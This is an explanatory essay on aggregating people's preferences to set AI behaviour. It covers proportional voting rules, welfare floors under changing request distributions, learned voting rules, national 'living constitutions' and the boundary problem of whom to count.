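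No fixed set of weights can guarantee every group its share within each batch of decisions, although the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger. Proportional sequential Borda, a voting rule from earlier research, avoids this by adjusting people's influence after each place in a ranking is filled. It ranks the Borda winner first, reduces the influence of those who contributed most to the winner's score, and repeats this for the next place.

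Baharav and colleagues compared the rules on three datasets after keeping only the two features that produced the most disagreement. Each person counted equally, so in a group of 404, each was entitled to agreement on 1/404 of comparisons. Converted into percentages, the results for the worst-served person were roughly:

| Dataset | Entitlement | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional sequential Borda |
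| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food donation (19 people) | 5.3% | 10% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Kidney allocation (404) | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 19% |
| Moral Machine (137) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3% | 22% |

The angular mean met the standard in all three cases, while ordinary averaging failed in two. But in the kidney data, a rule could meet the standard even if somebody disagreed with more than 99% of its decisions. The guarantee therefore helps a large group with similar views much more than a person with unusual ones. Proportional sequential Borda did far better, but it needs everybody's priorities for each new batch, so the developer can't publish one set of weights that explains every decision.

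### Maximising welfare in actual use

A developer may care more about how much people gain or lose than about how often each group gets its way. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a system by its total effect on people once it is in use.

Suppose an assistant chooses between a detailed and a brief answer. Let gₙ(z) be what person n gains from a detailed answer to request z instead of a brief one, and let p(z) be the probability that the assistant gives the detailed answer. The framework measures the person's welfare relative to tossing a coin:

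Uₙ = average over requests of gₙ(z) × (p(z) − 1/2).

The average counts each request as often as it occurs in use. The framework treats each person's gain as a weighted sum of features, so a short list of numbers, called the assistant's impact, describes everything that matters about its behaviour. Each number is how much of one feature the assistant's choices add compared with a coin toss. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. The impact space is the set of all impacts that some system could achieve. Because welfare is linear in the impact, a developer can find the best point in this space with standard linear optimisation.

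The formula for welfare shows why, as noted earlier, the choice with the highest average welfare stays the same when some requests become more common. Let ḡ(z) be the average gain across people. The developer wants to maximise the average over requests of

ḡ(z) × (p(z) − 1/2),

so the assistant should always give the detailed answer when ḡ(z) is positive and never when it is negative. The sign of ḡ(z) does not depend on the deployment distribution.

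Limits on harm, by contrast, do depend on how common each request is. Suppose two groups of equal size gain or lose these amounts from a detailed answer:

| Type of request | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Travel | −1 | +3 | +1 |

Detailed answers are best on average for both types. Adding a floor means that neither group may be worse off than with a coin toss.

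| | Half of requests are medical | 80% are medical, no floor | 80% are medical, with the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare of group 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Welfare of group 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When half the requests are medical, the floor makes no difference, because group 2 gains more from the travel answers than it loses from the medical ones. Once medical requests rise above 60%, group 2 falls below the floor. At 80%, the assistant can meet the floor only by giving detailed answers to about 69% of medical requests, which halves average welfare. The effect is the same as raising group 2's weight in the average from 0.5 to 1 and then choosing the mixture that just meets the floor.

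A developer that checked the floor at launch could therefore breach it later without changing the assistant. It could instead set a floor for each type of request, which would hold however common each type became. But the groups disagree about both types, so the developer could avoid making any group worse off only by tossing a coin for every request, and average welfare would fall to zero. In practice, the developer has to keep measuring what people ask. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may not know even approximately how common each type of request is.

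Maximising the average doesn't protect against a change in the population either. If group 1 shrinks to less than a third of users, brief medical answers become better on average.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the framework on people's choices about kidneys, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and language model responses. For the responses, they used 2,387 raters from the five-country dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Simple averaging, standard RLHF and a rule that follows a randomly chosen person each left some of these raters worse off than a random choice would have. The floors prevented this, but stricter floors lowered average welfare more. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences.

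The tests assumed that requests in deployment would have the same distribution as those in each dataset, so they do not show how well a floor works when requests change. The protection a floor gives people is also limited by how well the developer understands their preferences. The fitted preferences predicted 88% of people's other choices about kidneys, but only 75% for language model responses and 60% for the car dilemmas.

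The assumption that gains add up across features seems less of a problem. When Wojtowicz and colleagues allowed for more complicated preferences, acting on the simpler ones lost at most 4% of welfare in any dataset.

### Learning a voting rule from data

People designed the rules discussed so far by writing down a formula and studying its properties. Researchers can also train a neural network to act as the rule. The network takes a profile and returns a winner, and training penalises it for violating properties the researchers want, for example by rejecting a Condorcet winner or giving somebody a reason to lie. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that the aim is to discover rules with better combinations of properties than known rules have.

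The impossibility theorems still apply to learned rules. If no rule can satisfy a set of properties on every profile, a trained network will fail to satisfy them all on some profiles. But training can move these failures to profiles that are rare in the data. This helps while the electorate stays the same, but becomes a weakness when it changes, because rare profiles may become common.

Suppose a learned rule violates a property on 1% of familiar profiles and 40% of unusual ones. If 1% of the training profiles are unusual, the rule violates the property about 1.4% of the time and looks reliable. If newcomers make half the profiles unusual, the same rule violates it 20.5% of the time.

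*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of this research, calls properties learned in this way fragile. Its clearest examples come from auctions. To discourage false bids, researchers train a network while a second procedure searches for lies that would benefit a bidder, and they penalise the network for each one found. If the search is weak, it misses some profitable lies. The auction then appears to discourage false bids in training but fails to do so when bidders search harder or when their valuations change.

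Properties built into a network's structure are safer. A network's design can guarantee that swapping two people's votes never changes the result, whoever they are. Researchers have used similar designs for auctions, and have also built auction networks whose structure removes the incentive to lie, as long as bidders' valuations fit the model. Such structures limit which rules a network can learn, and they exist for only some properties.

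The alternative is to prove that a trained rule has a property on every profile in a given domain. The review reports progress for a few restricted kinds of auction, but lists such proofs and robustness to changed data among the field's open problems. Most of the evidence that learned mechanisms work well also comes from auctions, where they have matched known optimal designs and sometimes earned more revenue than standard ones. A developer could reasonably use a learned rule to search for ideas, but it would be unwise to use one to set AI values for future users without first testing it on profiles very unlike the training data.

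### Separate specifications and new consultations

If groups want different things, a developer can sometimes give them different results. In the example with proposals A and B, it could use A for groups 1 and 3 and B for group 2. Support would then be at least 65% in every group, however their sizes changed. No single rule for all three could guarantee more than 50%.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose separate specifications for countries that build their own AI models, with Denmark as their main example. They argue that a country that doesn't write its own AI constitution will probably end up with the values of foreign AI companies.

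They want such a document to have five qualities. It should be iterative, with a defined way to revise it, and modular, so that people can revise one part at a time. It should be justifiable, with a recorded source for each statement, and positional, stating who wrote it and for whom. It should also be legitimate, which they think requires the people it affects to take part.

The proposal also records disagreement instead of removing it. Each provision has one of three labels:

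- Settled: people agree after deliberation, or the provision protects something basic such as human rights.
- Contested: people still disagree, so the document includes a main version and at least one minority version.
- Underdetermined: the document deliberately leaves the question open, for example because the law differs between countries where people use the model.

A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, comes from an identifiable part of the population, and concerns values rather than facts. Whoever asks for the label must show that all three conditions hold, so that the deliberative body cannot use it just to avoid difficult decisions. If opinion changes, later participants can use the minority version as an alternative. The record also shows whether the same people lose in every round. *Collective Constitutional AI*, by contrast, did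 not record such disagreements in its final text.

When a provision is contested, Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model could present several reasonable positions, use the main version unless a particular service selects a minority one, or refer the matter to a person. They leave this choice to those who train and deploy the model, which gives developers considerable influence over the questions that divide people most.

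In a simulation of the process, the constitution remained stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held 75% of the seats on the deliberative body. This is useful evidence about sabotage, although the result depends heavily on the assumption about the seats. It is not evidence that the process would follow a real change in public opinion, because a body that rejected every proposal would also keep the constitution stable.

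National specifications also do not resolve disagreements within each country, and they cannot settle questions where one person's choice affects others, such as whether an assistant may help someone write manipulative political messages.

### When to ask again

Beltoft and colleagues plan scheduled reviews. They recognise that deciding what triggers a revision is a value judgment that somebody makes before the public takes part. A fixed schedule stops a developer from consulting people only when it expects a convenient answer, but it can miss sudden changes, such as the arrival of many more patients in the medical example.

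A developer could therefore also announce specific triggers for a new consultation. In that example, the majority for leaving out warnings disappears once health workers fall below 40% of users, so the developer could promise a new vote at that point. Other triggers could include a new language or country, a new ability that earlier participants had no chance to consider, or a new model that applies the same principles differently.

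User counts don't show whether people within a group have changed their minds, so the developer would also need to repeat a few questions regularly. With 200 randomly chosen people from each group, the margin of error for each group would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a large change before paying for a full consultation. A consultation eventually goes out of date even if no other trigger occurs, as the simulated juries from different centuries illustrate.

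Revising too often also causes problems. Beltoft and colleagues warn that a constitution that changes too easily no longer constrains anyone. Revising one part at a time takes less work, but it can bring back the discursive dilemma if new users change a general principle and leave the rule for a particular case alone. The organisers should therefore check that a revised part is consistent with the rest of the document before adopting it.

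### Who is entitled to be counted?

Every approach here assumes that somebody has already decided whose preferences count. A group cannot decide its own membership by vote, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

A common rule is to include everyone whose interests a decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this rule is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who takes part. To avoid the circle, he concluded, the group would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean almost everyone in the world.

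This matters for AI because the people who use a system are often not the ones it affects most. If a political campaign's staff use an assistant to write messages to voters, a consultation limited to users would leave out the voters. Similarly, if Danish officials used a national model to handle asylum applications, a consultation of Danish citizens would leave out the applicants, who would have a great deal at stake.

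*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* counts all affected people as stakeholders, including the general public. It allows advocacy groups or regulators to represent those who lack technical knowledge. It accepts that some groups may deserve more weight in particular decisions, and proposes to set those weights democratically, perhaps through a council that experts advise. This only moves the boundary problem, since somebody has to choose the council.

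Beltoft and colleagues face a similar tension, because they hold that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it, yet they write for national constitutions. They accept that the people who start such a process cannot already have democratic authority for it, and see this as a reason to be open about who designed the process rather than to abandon it.

A developer can improve on current practice without a complete theory. It could start with people whose exclusion is hard to defend on any theory, such as the voters and asylum applicants in these examples. It could also state in the specification whom it counted and why, so that the people it left out have a stated decision and reasons to challenge.
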